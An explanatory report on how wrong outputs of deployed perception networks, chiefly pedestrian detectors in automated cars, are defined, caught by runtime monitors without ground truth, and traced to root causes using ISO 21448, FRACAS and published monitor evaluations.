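# Failure Reporting and Root-Cause Analysis for Deployed Perception Networks

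## What is a field failure of a perception network, and what counts as its cause?

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data into a description of what is there. In an automated car, the sensors are cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and a typical output is "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead, slightly to the left". In a hospital, the input may be a CT scan and the output a mark over a suspected bleed. These networks are sometimes wrong in service. Failure reporting means noticing and recording the wrong outputs, and root-cause analysis means finding out why they happened so that engineers can prevent them from recurring. Engineers developed both practices long before neural networks, for machines that wear out, break, or contain an identifiable design mistake, but a network that misses a pedestrian often shows none of these faults.

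### How the network gets its behaviour

Automated cars commonly have a chain of four modules: sensing, perception, planning and control. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) describes how the perception module takes in camera images and passes the planning module either a list of detected objects or a map that gives every pixel a class, such as road or person. In the simplest version of this design, the planner works only from the list, so a pedestrian missing from it doesn't affect where the car goes.

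An image is a grid of numbers. The network multiplies and adds these numbers in many successive layers, using other numbers called weights. A large detector has millions of weights. For each candidate object, the network produces a position, a class and a score between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a threshold, and candidates that score above it go into the list of detected objects.

No programmer writes the weights. Training sets them. Annotators first draw boxes around the pedestrians in a large collection of images, and these boxes serve as the ground truth, the correct answer for each image. A training program then runs the network on an image, measures how far the output lies from the ground truth, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the gap. After a very large number of such steps the engineers freeze the weights and install the same copy in every car. In symbols,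 training searches for weights θ that make this average small:

R(θ) = (1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is one of n training images, y_i its ground truth, f_θ(x_i) the network's output, and L the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, by Abrecht, Hirsch and two other Bosch engineers (2024), discusses two important features of this formula. First, standard loss functions give every example the same weight, whereas safety engineers define risk as exposure multiplied by severity. A developer who wants a pedestrian in the car's path to count for more than one behind a fence has to weight the loss or show the network more images of pedestrians in the path. Second, the n images are a sample with few examples of rare conditions. If 200 out of 100,000 training images show a pedestrian against a low sun, a network that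 fails on all 200 can still be right on 99.8 per cent of the collection, and training will have done little to correct those failures.

A wrong output from a perception network usually can't be traced to a faulty line of code. A programmer who steps through the calculation will find each multiplication done correctly with the weights that training produced. Sometimes there is a line to repair, such as one that swaps the red and blue channels when preparing the images or attaches the wrong time to a frame. Otherwise the weakness is spread over millions of weights, none of which is wrong on its own. Nobody can check all of the network's behaviour in advance either, because, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, there are far too many possible functions from images to outputs to analyse exhaustively.

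### From a weakness to a hazard

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), is the car industry's standard for vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). ISO lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly as one cause, which it describes as particularly relevant to machine learning.

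An invented case shows how the standard's terms relate to each other. An automated car is driving at 50 km/h towards a crossing, with the sun low and straight ahead. A woman in a grey coat steps onto the road 40 metres in front of the car.

The chain starts long before that afternoon, with what ISO calls a functional insufficiency. This may be a gap in the specification or a performance insufficiency, which is a limit of technical capability. In this case, the network is poor at separating dark figures from glare. Every copy has had this weakness since the end of training, even on cloudy days, when there was no glare to reveal it.

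The triggering condition is the specific circumstance that then activates the insufficiency. Here, "low sun" is loose shorthand for sun within a few degrees of the direction of travel, a grey coat, and perhaps a wet road that doubles the glare. ISO allows for several conditions that build up gradually.

Together they produce an output insufficiency, ISO's term for the wrong output of a single element. The network gives the woman a score of 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5, so she is absent from the list. Her score does not pass the threshold until 18 metres.

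This leads to hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level because the car holds its speed. If the car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If it starts to react 18 metres from the crossing, it gets there at about 28 km/h. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on other factors, which ISO treats as contributing to the harm but not as its source. In this version, the woman looks up and steps back.

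Any step in the chain can fail to lead to the next. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a network confuses an unfamiliar road sign that requires drivers to stop with a different sign that also requires stopping. The output is wrong, but the car still stops. In the low-sun case, a lidar with its own network might have put the woman on the list. ISO would then call the camera network's insufficiency a multiple-point insufficiency, which leads to hazardous behaviour only in conjunction with insufficiencies in other elements. With the camera alone, it would be a single-point insufficiency.

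A human supervisor adds a parallel chain of causes. ISO gives the example of a car on a motorway with an assistance system that the driver must watch, and a cabin camera that checks whether the driver is watching. Harm then requires an inattentive driver and conditions that make both the driving system and the cabin camera fail, and low sun could well cause both failures.

Tracing a failure back to its cause is also harder than following a cause forward to its effect, because different causes can produce the same wrong output. A detector may miss a stop sign because someone has stuck an adversarial patch (a pattern that disrupts the network's output) on it, or because the training images contained no sign of that type. In both cases, the planner receives no detection of the sign. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that addressing the wrong output directly will not be enough, since different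 weaknesses behind it call for different measures.

### Broken parts, and a tangle of words

Random hardware faults, such as a cracked solder joint in the camera or a memory cell that flips one bit of one weight, can also make a pedestrian vanish from the list. They affect a particular unit, a workshop can usually fix them by replacing a part, and a different standard, ISO 26262, covers them. The low-sun case can be told apart from these faults because a second car with the same software and sound hardware should also miss the woman in the same place and light, and a new camera of the same type would make no difference.

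Insufficiencies are harder to separate from design mistakes. ISO 26262 also covers systematic faults in hardware and software, and ISO concedes that an insufficiency could be interpreted as one. It keeps the two standards separate because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with deviations from it. A network that performs poorly in low sun may not deviate from any written requirement.

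Writers also use "error" and "failure" to mean different things. In computer science, the standard taxonomy of faults, errors and failures comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie describes a chain in which a fault, once activated, becomes an error, the error propagates and becomes a failure, and the failure may cause a new fault elsewhere. The labels therefore depend on where one draws the system's boundary. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* ("DNN" stands for deep neural network, "HAD" for highly automated driving), Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) treat the whole vehicle as the system. For them, a missed pedestrian is an error, and a failure occurs only when the vehicle itself malfunctions, for example by braking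 unnecessarily.

| | Usage here | ISO | Sämann and colleagues | Laprie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network is weak on backlit figures | insufficiency | functional insufficiency | DNN insufficiency | fault |
| Low sun, grey coat | triggering condition | triggering condition | triggering event | what activates the fault |
| The woman is not on the list | field failure | output insufficiency | error | failure of the network, error within the car |
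| The car does not brake | hazardous behaviour | hazardous behaviour | failure | failure of the car |

From here on, a field failure is a wrong output of a network in service that matters for the system's task, whether or not harm follows. The case of the woman in the grey coat is a field failure even though she walked away. Missing a person on a fourth-floor balcony is not, since the car has no use for the information. This report uses "fault" only for broken hardware and wrong code, and "error" only in the phrase "error rate". A wrong output can be a field failure even if it violated no specification. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, likewise counts it as a service failure when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

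### What counts as a cause

Ask why the car missed the woman, and several people can give different answers that are all true.

A colleague watching the recording will say that the sun washed out the contrast around the pedestrian. An engineer who has checked each module will blame the camera network, because the planner and brakes responded correctly to the object list they received. The data team may find that only 200 of the 100,000 training images showed a backlit pedestrian. Someone who asks why there were so few may learn that the recording crews worked from nine to three, when the sun is high, and that the release test required a good average over all images but no separate figure for low sun.

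In this report, a root cause is a factor in design, data, deployment or operation whose correction would have prevented the failure and others of its kind. This definition is counterfactual because it compares what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. Accident investigators use the same test. *Failure in Safety-Critical Systems*, a handbook of incident reporting, uses counterfactual reasoning to separate the causal factors of an incident from its context (Johnson, 2003, start of the chapter *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*). It then separates root causes, which threaten future safety, from causal factors specific to one incident.

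The sun is the triggering condition, not a cause. The network would have detected the woman without it, which meets the first half of the test, but nobody can correct the sun, as the second half requires. The manufacturer can keep its cars off the road at that hour, which reduces exposure but does not fix the weakness. The thin training data and the release test both qualify as causes, and the release test is the deeper one. More backlit images might end this kind of miss. A release test that reported each lighting condition separately might also have exposed the same gap for fog or for oncoming headlights at night. A deeper cause accounts for more failures but is usually harder to prove.

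Causes are hard to prove at every level because the record of a failure shows what happened, but not what would have happened otherwise. "More backlit images would have prevented this" remains a prediction until somebody retrains the network and runs the recorded scene through it again. The counterfactual test can also miss real causes. Suppose the woman had also been half hidden behind a parked van, and either the glare or the van alone would have been enough for the network to miss her. Correcting only one would have changed nothing, so an investigator who applied the test strictly would have to conclude that neither was a cause.

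### The objection that there is no root cause

Some people who study accidents reject the idea of a root cause. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook, a physician who studied patient safety, calls attribution to a root cause "fundamentally wrong". He argues that complex systems have many layers of defence, so a catastrophe takes several small failures at once, none of which is enough by itself. In his view, singling one out reflects a social need to blame something specific more than any technical understanding.

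Nancy Leveson, who teaches system safety at MIT, objects on more practical grounds. Her course slides, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, warn of "root cause seduction", in which believing in a root cause gives investigators an illusion of control. They settle on an operator's mistake or a technical defect and fix that symptom, while the process that produced it continues. Slides on the site of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF credit the phrase to John Carroll and add that choosing one event from a chain as the root is arbitrary. According to *Get To The Root Of Accidents*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, management pressures are perhaps the most important factors to fix and are also the most likely to be left out of accident reports.

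Much of this is right. In the low-sun case, all four answers above are true, and an investigator who stopped at "the camera network missed her" would have repaired nothing. But the objection weakens the idea of a single cause more than it weakens the practice of root-cause analysis. Investigators only need to find a factor whose correction prevents recurrence, and Cook's own premise implies that there is one. If each of the small failures was necessary, then removing any of them would have prevented that accident.

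Cook replies that an identical accident was very unlikely anyway, because the mixture of hidden flaws in a complex system changes all the time, so measures aimed at the last link of the chain achieve little. This is persuasive for a hospital ward or a whole transport system, but much less so for a network with frozen weights. Its weakness in low sun stays the same from day to day, and every car in the fleet has it. A collision may well be a one-off combination in Cook's sense, but the missed detection that contributed to it recurs and can be studied. That is a reason to investigate field failures without waiting for collisions, and to write "root causes" in the plural.

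### The closed loop, and where it breaks

Reliability engineers have long had a routine for turning failures into corrections. The US Navy laid it down in MIL-STD-2155, a standard dated 24 July 1985, under the name Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action System, or FRACAS. In December 1995 a handbook superseded the standard, according to EverySpec's *MIL-HDBK-2155* (1995), with the aim still of preventing recurrence. The Reliability Analysis Center's *A Primer for DoD Reliability, Maintainability, Safety and Logistics Standards* (1992) goes through the steps:

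1. Someone documents every failure, with the item, the symptoms, the conditions at the time and any signal from built-in tests.
2. Engineers verify it, either by making the item fail again or from physical evidence such as leakage residue.
3. They trace it down to a replaceable part, and verify the failure again at each level on the way.
4. They analyse the suspect part, if necessary by dissection or X-ray, until they have the root cause.
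5. They devise a corrective action that will prevent recurrence in this and similar equipment, or record why they took none.
6. They check that the action works and close the report, which they can reopen if the failure comes back.

The loop is closed because the findings return to the people who make design decisions. The Reliability Analysis Center also warns that losing evidence by discarding the failed item too early is a major risk. The same warning applies to a perception network, where the evidence is the raw sensor recording.

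FRACAS was meant for software as well as equipment, and much of it suits a network. Step 2 may be easier than it is for a gearbox, because the network should repeat the same miss when given the recorded images and the same weights. Step 3 works less well, because a failed network leaves no physical residue to find, and replacing a suspect part tells an engineer little when every spare is an identical copy.

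A more basic problem is that the loop treats each failure as an anomaly with its own cause, whereas developers release a network knowing that some of its outputs will be wrong. Safety standards can allow for this. ISO mentions a maximum number of incidents per hour as one possible criterion of acceptable risk. But a single report may then describe an error of a kind the developer already expected. Suppose the developer accepted a miss rate of 1 per cent for pedestrians at a given distance, and the fleet then misses 3 out of 100 in low sun. If the encounters are independent, a network performing exactly at the accepted rate would miss three or more about 8 per cent of the time, so the three reports may reveal nothing new. Eight misses out of 100 would be strong evidence of a higher miss rate in low sun, since chance would produce eight or more in fewer than one in 100,000 such samples. Investigators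 would then need to explain the higher rate, which cannot be seen in the report of any single miss.

The number of failures is also a problem. A thousand cars that each drive eight hours a day and process ten images a second produce 288 million outputs daily. If one in a million is wrong in a way that matters, there are 288 field failures a day, and no team can take each of them through six steps. The Navy's routine makes a modest provision for overload, a monthly summary of the ten most significant failures, but somebody must work out which of a network's failures belong together before writing such a summary.

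Closing a report is also harder for a perception network than for a mechanical part such as a redesigned bracket, which either cracks again or doesn't. Retraining changes all the weights together, so it may reduce misses in low sun without eliminating them, and it may increase misses at night. Rechecking only the original scene would reveal neither problem, so the choice of remedy needs separate treatment.

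The whole loop depends on step 1, which assumes that somebody notices the failure. Broken hardware often leaks, makes a noise or triggers a warning from a built-in test. When the network missed the woman in the grey coat, it delivered its list on time and in the correct format, and the list looked just like the one for an empty road. Annotators had drawn the ground truth by hand for the training images, but there was none on the road to expose the miss. A runtime monitor, a component that judges during operation whether to trust an output, therefore has to work without ground truth.

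## How can a wrong output be caught when the right answer is unknown?

Annotators could supply the ground truth by labelling the recordings afterwards, but they could not keep up with a fleet that produces 288 million outputs a day, and their labels would arrive too late to help a car approaching a crossing.

A runtime monitor relies on a substitute for the ground truth, a quantity that can be calculated without it and that tends to be different when the network is wrong. The monitor calculates this quantity, the alarm score s(x), for an input x and raises an alarm whenever the score passes a threshold. The car may then slow down, hand control to a person or a simpler system, or save the recording for engineers to look at. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveyed the substitutes that researchers had tried, which drew on past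 successes and failures, inconsistencies between outputs, or the network's own uncertainty.

### Confidence and disagreement

The cheapest substitute is a by-product of the network's normal calculation. For each class k, the last layer of a classifier produces a number z_k, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

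The largest p_k is the softmax confidence, and the monitor raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold. Suppose that for the image patch containing the woman in the grey coat, the logits are 2 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 4 for background. The formula gives probabilities of 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84, so the network outputs "background" with a confidence of 0.84. If the threshold is 0.7, the monitor raises no alarm. If the pedestrian logit had been 3.9, the network would still have output "background", but with a confidence of only 0.51 against 0.46 for pedestrian, and the monitor would have raised an alarm.

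Softmax confidence can flag close calls, but it misses mistakes the network makes with high confidence. A score of 0.84 does not guarantee that the network is right 84 per cent of the time. Rahman and colleagues point out that networks often give wrong answers with high confidence on data that differ from their training and test sets, which is when a monitor would be most useful.

An ensemble is a more expensive alternative. Engineers train several networks for the same task from different random starting weights, run all of them on each image, and measure how far they disagree. The measure uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when two classes have half each. With M networks, the disagreement is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy:

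I(x) = H((1/M) Σ_m p_m) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

Four networks that choose between "person" and "no person" show why the subtraction is there:

| Scores for "person" | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In the top row, every network's output is uncertain, perhaps because the image really is ambiguous. In the middle row, each network gives a confident output but the outputs conflict, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. The bottom row is the dangerous case if a person is there. All four networks were trained on the same images, and if only 200 of those showed a backlit pedestrian, all four may well have the same weakness, and an ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members make.

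Running four networks also takes four times the computing. A common shortcut, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times, randomly switching off different parts each time, and treats each run as a separate network.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A different idea is to ask whether the input resembles the training data at all. Softmax discards some of the information that would help with this, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of −8, −9 and −6 give the same 0.84 for background as 2, 1 and 4 did. The energy score keeps the difference:

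E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The energy is −4.2 for the original logits and +5.8 for the lower ones. High energy means no class has a high logit, which the monitor treats as a sign that the input is out-of-distribution, or unlike the training images.

Distance scores compare the new image with the training images directly. Engineers pass the training images through the network and store the values h from an inner layer, then calculate their mean μ and their covariance matrix C, which describes how the values spread around the mean. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image is

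d(x) = √[(h(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)]

Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images hardly varied. A simpler version uses the distance to, say, the fifth-nearest training image.

These scores don't measure unfamiliarity very well. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that methods based on uncertainty treat uncertainty as unfamiliarity, and that methods based on the network's internal values treat distance between those values as unfamiliarity. A network can be uncertain about an ordinary pedestrian who is half hidden, and it may confidently label an animal missing from its training data as a dog because the two look alike. Li and colleagues find that larger models and more training data do not remove this mismatch.

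Even a monitor that recognised unfamiliar inputs perfectly would miss some wrong outputs and reject some correct ones, because a network can fail on an ordinary image and succeed on one unlike any it has trained on. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown* (2024) points out that networks even make mistakes on their own training images. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore propose judging monitors by the wrong outputs they discard. They found that comparing monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs does not identify the one that is best at catching errors.

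In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, an experiment on aircraft landing, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector to find the runway in synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew a box that fit the runway too loosely. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images.

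They then added three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the range for a normal approach, which is part of the operational design domain. The second measured the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected values that were extreme compared with those of the training images. The third stored the range of last-layer values the detector had produced for correct detections, and rejected anything outside it. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

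| Monitor | Wrong images rejected (share of all images) | Good images rejected (share of all images) | Share of rejected images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Last-layer values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three together | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the images the detector got wrong, but they also rejected nearly a third of all images even though the detector had handled those correctly. The last column is more informative. Random rejection would pick a wrong image 20 per cent of the time, and the two monitors that check only the operating conditions or the image did barely better. On these images, unusual inputs or conditions therefore had almost nothing to do with detector errors.

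When Dario and colleagues added the mildest level of random noise, the detector was still right on 68 per cent of the images, but the image-property monitor rejected practically all of them. They defend this as a precaution, since such images are rare in practice. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82 per cent of the images, and the last-layer monitor caught only 6 per cent of these errors, probably because it relies on values from the network that the noise had disturbed. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

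### How to score a monitor

A fair comparison of monitors needs a measure that doesn't depend on one threshold. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of correct outputs that trigger a false alarm, at each threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct output. A monitor that guesses at random scores 50 per cent, and one that gives every failure a higher alarm score than every correct output scores 100 per cent.

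The false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection, often written FPR95, is a single point on this curve. It is the share of correct outputs that trigger an alarm when the threshold is set so that the monitor catches 95 per cent of failures. Papers on unfamiliar inputs often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. Readers need to check which definition a paper uses before comparing figures.

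Both measures ignore how often the network is wrong. Some monitoring methods change how the network trains, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a method can raise its AUROC by making the network worse, if the extra mistakes are easy to spot.

They recommend the risk–coverage curve, which takes both effects into account. To draw it, an engineer sorts the outputs from most to least confident and accepts them from the top. Coverage is the share of outputs accepted so far, and risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If two of ten outputs are wrong and both are at the bottom of the list, the risk stays at 0 until coverage passes 80 per cent and ends at 0.2. The average risk over the ten steps, which approximates the area under the curve (AURC), is 0.03. If one of the wrong outputs is third from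 the top instead, the average rises to 0.15. A lower AURC is better, and confident mistakes raise it the most.

Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare about a dozen scores on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples. They tested ordinary images, images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, unseen varieties of known classes, and new classes. No method from the literature beat plain softmax confidence across a realistic range of these conditions, although some softmax baselines averaged many dropout runs.

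In their tests of a modern network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, softmax confidence had a lower (better) AURC than the Mahalanobis distance on both ordinary images (0.014 against 0.021) and corrupted ones (0.069 against 0.083). The Mahalanobis distance did better only when images of new classes were included (0.219 against 0.238). Disagreement between 50 dropout runs of a smaller network did worse than that network's ordinary softmax on CIFAR-100, but better on the wildlife photographs.

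They also found that part of the softmax score's poor reputation may come from rounding. A computer that uses the standard 32 bits per number rounds many very high confidences to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 86 to 95 per cent without changing the network.

All of this concerns classifiers, which give one answer for every image. A detector can also report nothing, and then there is no detection to score. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found that the standard benchmark for unfamiliar objects doesn't penalise a detector for missing them. The benchmark takes a detector trained on, say, street scenes and runs it on photographs that should contain none of its classes. It counts every detection as a mistake and measures how well the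 alarm score separates these mistakes from normal detections. In one of the image sets, the detector reported nothing in 59 per cent of the photographs, so the published AUROC figures came from the other 41 per cent.

Montoya and colleagues removed photographs that contained known classes, sorted the rest by how much their objects resembled those classes, and counted how many of the unknown objects the methods found and flagged. The methods caught about 14 per cent, on average, of the objects that resembled known ones, and between 3 and 9 per cent of the least similar objects, depending on the type of score. AUROC had barely differed between similar and dissimilar objects. Montoya and colleagues note that a lower detection threshold might bring in more of the unknown objects. Even so, a monitor for missed pedestrians can't depend on the detector's own list of objects.

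### Training a second network to predict the misses

Engineers can train a second network to predict a detector's mistakes. They run the detector on labelled images, mark each image according to whether the detector failed on it, and train the second network to predict the mark. Rahman and colleagues trace the idea to work on human pose estimation from before the rise of deep learning.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, applied it to missed people. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on the photographs of people in COCO, a large public collection, and marked a photograph as unsafe if the detector had missed even one person. Their monitor takes in the detector's inner values together with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from images without labels. It turns the two into vectors of 64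 numbers each, a and b, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Training makes the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones. In service, a cosine below 0.843 triggers an alarm.

On 2,693 test photographs, the monitor had an AUROC of 92.9 per cent. Three methods designed for unfamiliar inputs scored between 52.5 and 54.3 per cent, little better than guessing. With the monitor's threshold set to reject 5 per cent of safe images, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3 per cent in all images. The share was higher only because the monitor had removed many of the photographs in which the detector missed people. Some of this filtering may be fairly easy, because the detector is likely to miss at least one person in a crowd.

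Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the other three methods favours their monitor, because it learned from labelled failures and the others did not. A simple network that learned from the same labels but used only the DINO description reached 69.1 per cent. When they replaced the angle in their own design with an ordinary classifier, the monitor reached 83.7 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining the detector's inner values with labelled failures, and very little from the geometry.

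Unfamiliar images are harder for this monitor too. Zimmermann and colleagues tested it with the same threshold on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. The share of people detected in accepted images rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent on average, so the detector still missed about two in three. In bad weather, the case closest to driving, the share rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. In their conclusion, they claim 85 per cent for unfamiliar images as well, but their results table contradicts this.

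A learned monitor can only recognise the kinds of failure it has seen examples of. If annotators never labelled a backlit pedestrian that the detector missed, the monitor cannot flag that kind of miss. The monitor also adds computation because the car must run DINO alongside the detector, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave the resulting delay for future work.

### Comparing views of the same scene

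The methods so far check one image at a time, but a car records a continuous stream of images, often from several cameras. Physical objects don't disappear for a tenth of a second, so if the detector reports another car in one image and not in the next, at least one of the two outputs is probably wrong.

Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, built an early system on this principle. It looks for missed objects in four steps:

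1. The detector reports an object in one image.
2. A tracker, which follows a patch of image without needing to recognise what it shows, estimates where the object should be in the next image.
3. The system compares the tracked boxes with the new detections. A tracked box that no detection overlaps by at least half is a suspected miss.
4. A small classifier decides whether the suspicion is justified or whether the tracker has slipped. It uses the size and position of the box, for example, and how far it overlaps with other boxes.

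A second version compares the left and right images of a stereo camera. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the system can calculate the distance between these positions, called the disparity, without knowing what the object is. It uses the disparity to work out where each detection in the right image should appear in the left one. If the detector found nothing there, that is also a suspected miss.

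Ramanagopal and colleagues trained everything on scenes from a video game, then tested it on real driving recordings from KITTI, looking only for missed cars. They measured average precision, which is the share of alarms that are real, averaged as the threshold loosens to catch more of the misses. With the best of their three detectors, the tracking version scored 0.94 and the stereo version 0.88. Without the classifier, treating every suspicion as a miss would have given 0.87 and 0.81. The classifier helped more with the weakest detector, raising the tracking version's score from 0.65 to 0.87. With the best detector, the two versions flagged 1,335 and 1,509 misses, but only 493 of these were the same.

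These figures look far better than the ones for single images, but they cover only the cases that the system flagged as suspicious. Ramanagopal and colleagues note that the system can't flag an object that the detector never detects. The network misses the woman in the grey coat from 40 metres to 18, so the tracker has nothing to follow for most of the approach. Engineers who have the recording could still find the earlier misses for a failure report by running the tracker backwards from the first detection at 18 metres, though that would be too late to help the car.

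A sensor of another type, such as a lidar, which doesn't depend on sunlight, can help with objects the camera network misses. Rahman and colleagues describe a system that found the road's edges from lidar points and used them to check a camera network that marks the road surface. But two sensors can fail together, for instance in heavy fog, and agree on the wrong answer. A disagreement also doesn't show which one is wrong.

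### Rare failures and false alarms

Even a monitor that does very well on these measures can produce alarms that are nearly all false when failures are rare. Suppose a network processes a million frames and fails on 100 of them. A monitor catches 95 per cent of the failures and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the correct outputs, which is better than any result in the experiments above. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1 per cent of the 999,900 correct outputs), so only 0.94 per cent of its alarms are real.

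In general, if π is the share of frames on which the network fails, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, f. For half of the alarms in the example to be real, f would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on π. The runway experiment also gives a more favourable picture than real service would, since one image in five was wrong. Its last-layer monitor caught 20 per cent of the wrong images and rejected 8 per cent of the good ones. At the same rates, with one failure in 10,000 images, about one alarm in 4,200 would be real.

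A car that braked at every such alarm would itself be dangerous. Waiting until an alarm has persisted for several frames removes isolated false alarms but delays the response, and at 50 km/h a car travels about 7 metres in half a second. Waiting doesn't help against false alarms with a lasting cause, such as a dirty lens or an odd billboard, because they recur in frame after frame.

A monitor that is useless as an emergency brake can still be a good filter for failure reporting, where it selects the recordings that people should look at. With the same numbers as above, a person has to check on average 10,000 randomly chosen frames to find one failure, but only 106 frames with an alarm. An annotation team could label all 10,094 frames with an alarm, about 1 per cent of the total, and find 95 of the 100 failures. These would be a biased sample, though, because the five failures without an alarm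 are likely to be the confident, unremarkable kind that the monitor is bad at detecting.

### Watching many inputs at once

Engineers can sometimes detect a problem with a network without identifying any wrong output, by looking for a difference between the data it was tested on and the data it receives in use. This difference is called a distribution shift. The standard tool for finding one is a two-sample test, which compares a batch of recent inputs with a batch from the test set to assess whether both could have come from the same source.

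Images have too many pixels to compare directly, so each image must first be reduced to a few numbers. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared several ways to do this on simulated shifts. The best method overall was to take the softmax outputs of an already trained classifier and run a separate test for each class.

The test they applied to each number was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F_test(s) be the share of test images with a score of at most s, and F_field(s) the same share for images from service. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

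D = max_s |F_test(s) − F_field(s)|

If 10 per cent of the test images and 18 per cent of the field images have a confidence of 0.8 or less, then D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is at least 0.08. With n images in each batch, chance alone produces a gap larger than about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5 per cent of the time. For 1,000 images this limit is 0.061, so a gap of 0.08 counts as a shift. For 100 images the limit is 0.19, so the same gap could be due to chance. Testing ten different scores makes a false alarm more likely. The usual correction is to use a stricter significance level for each score, which raises the limit for 1,000 images to 0.077.

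The result is easy to misread because, with a million images per batch, the limit drops to 0.002 and the test will detect that the leaves have turned brown, whether or not this affects the network. The formula also assumes that the images are independent. A thousand consecutive frames from one drive show much the same street and carry far less information than a thousand frames from different drives, so the test will report shifts too often if it is run on consecutive frames.

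Conversely, a serious problem may be too rare to show up. If low sun affects one frame in a thousand, it can move D by at most 0.001, and detecting a gap that small requires about 3.7 million independent images per batch. If low sun is as common in the test set as on the road, there is no shift to detect, even though the network misses backlit pedestrians in both batches.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

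A shift test does not measure how many outputs are wrong. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simple way to estimate this for classifiers. The method, Average Thresholded Confidence, needs one labelled set from development and a batch of unlabelled inputs from service.

Suppose the network is right on 92 per cent of the labelled images. The engineer sets a confidence threshold so that the share of these images below it equals the error rate, 8 per cent. If that threshold is 0.71, the engineer then finds what share of the unlabelled field images have a confidence below 0.71. If it is 15 per cent, the estimated accuracy in service is 85 per cent.

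The method relies on the number of images below t rising and falling with the number of mistakes, though the images below t need not be the wrong ones. This relationship can fail when the network makes confident mistakes. In the low-sun example, the network's confidence in "background" was 0.84, which is above t, so the estimate counts that miss as a correct answer. If glare causes mistakes without lowering the network's confidence, accuracy falls but the estimate stays the same.

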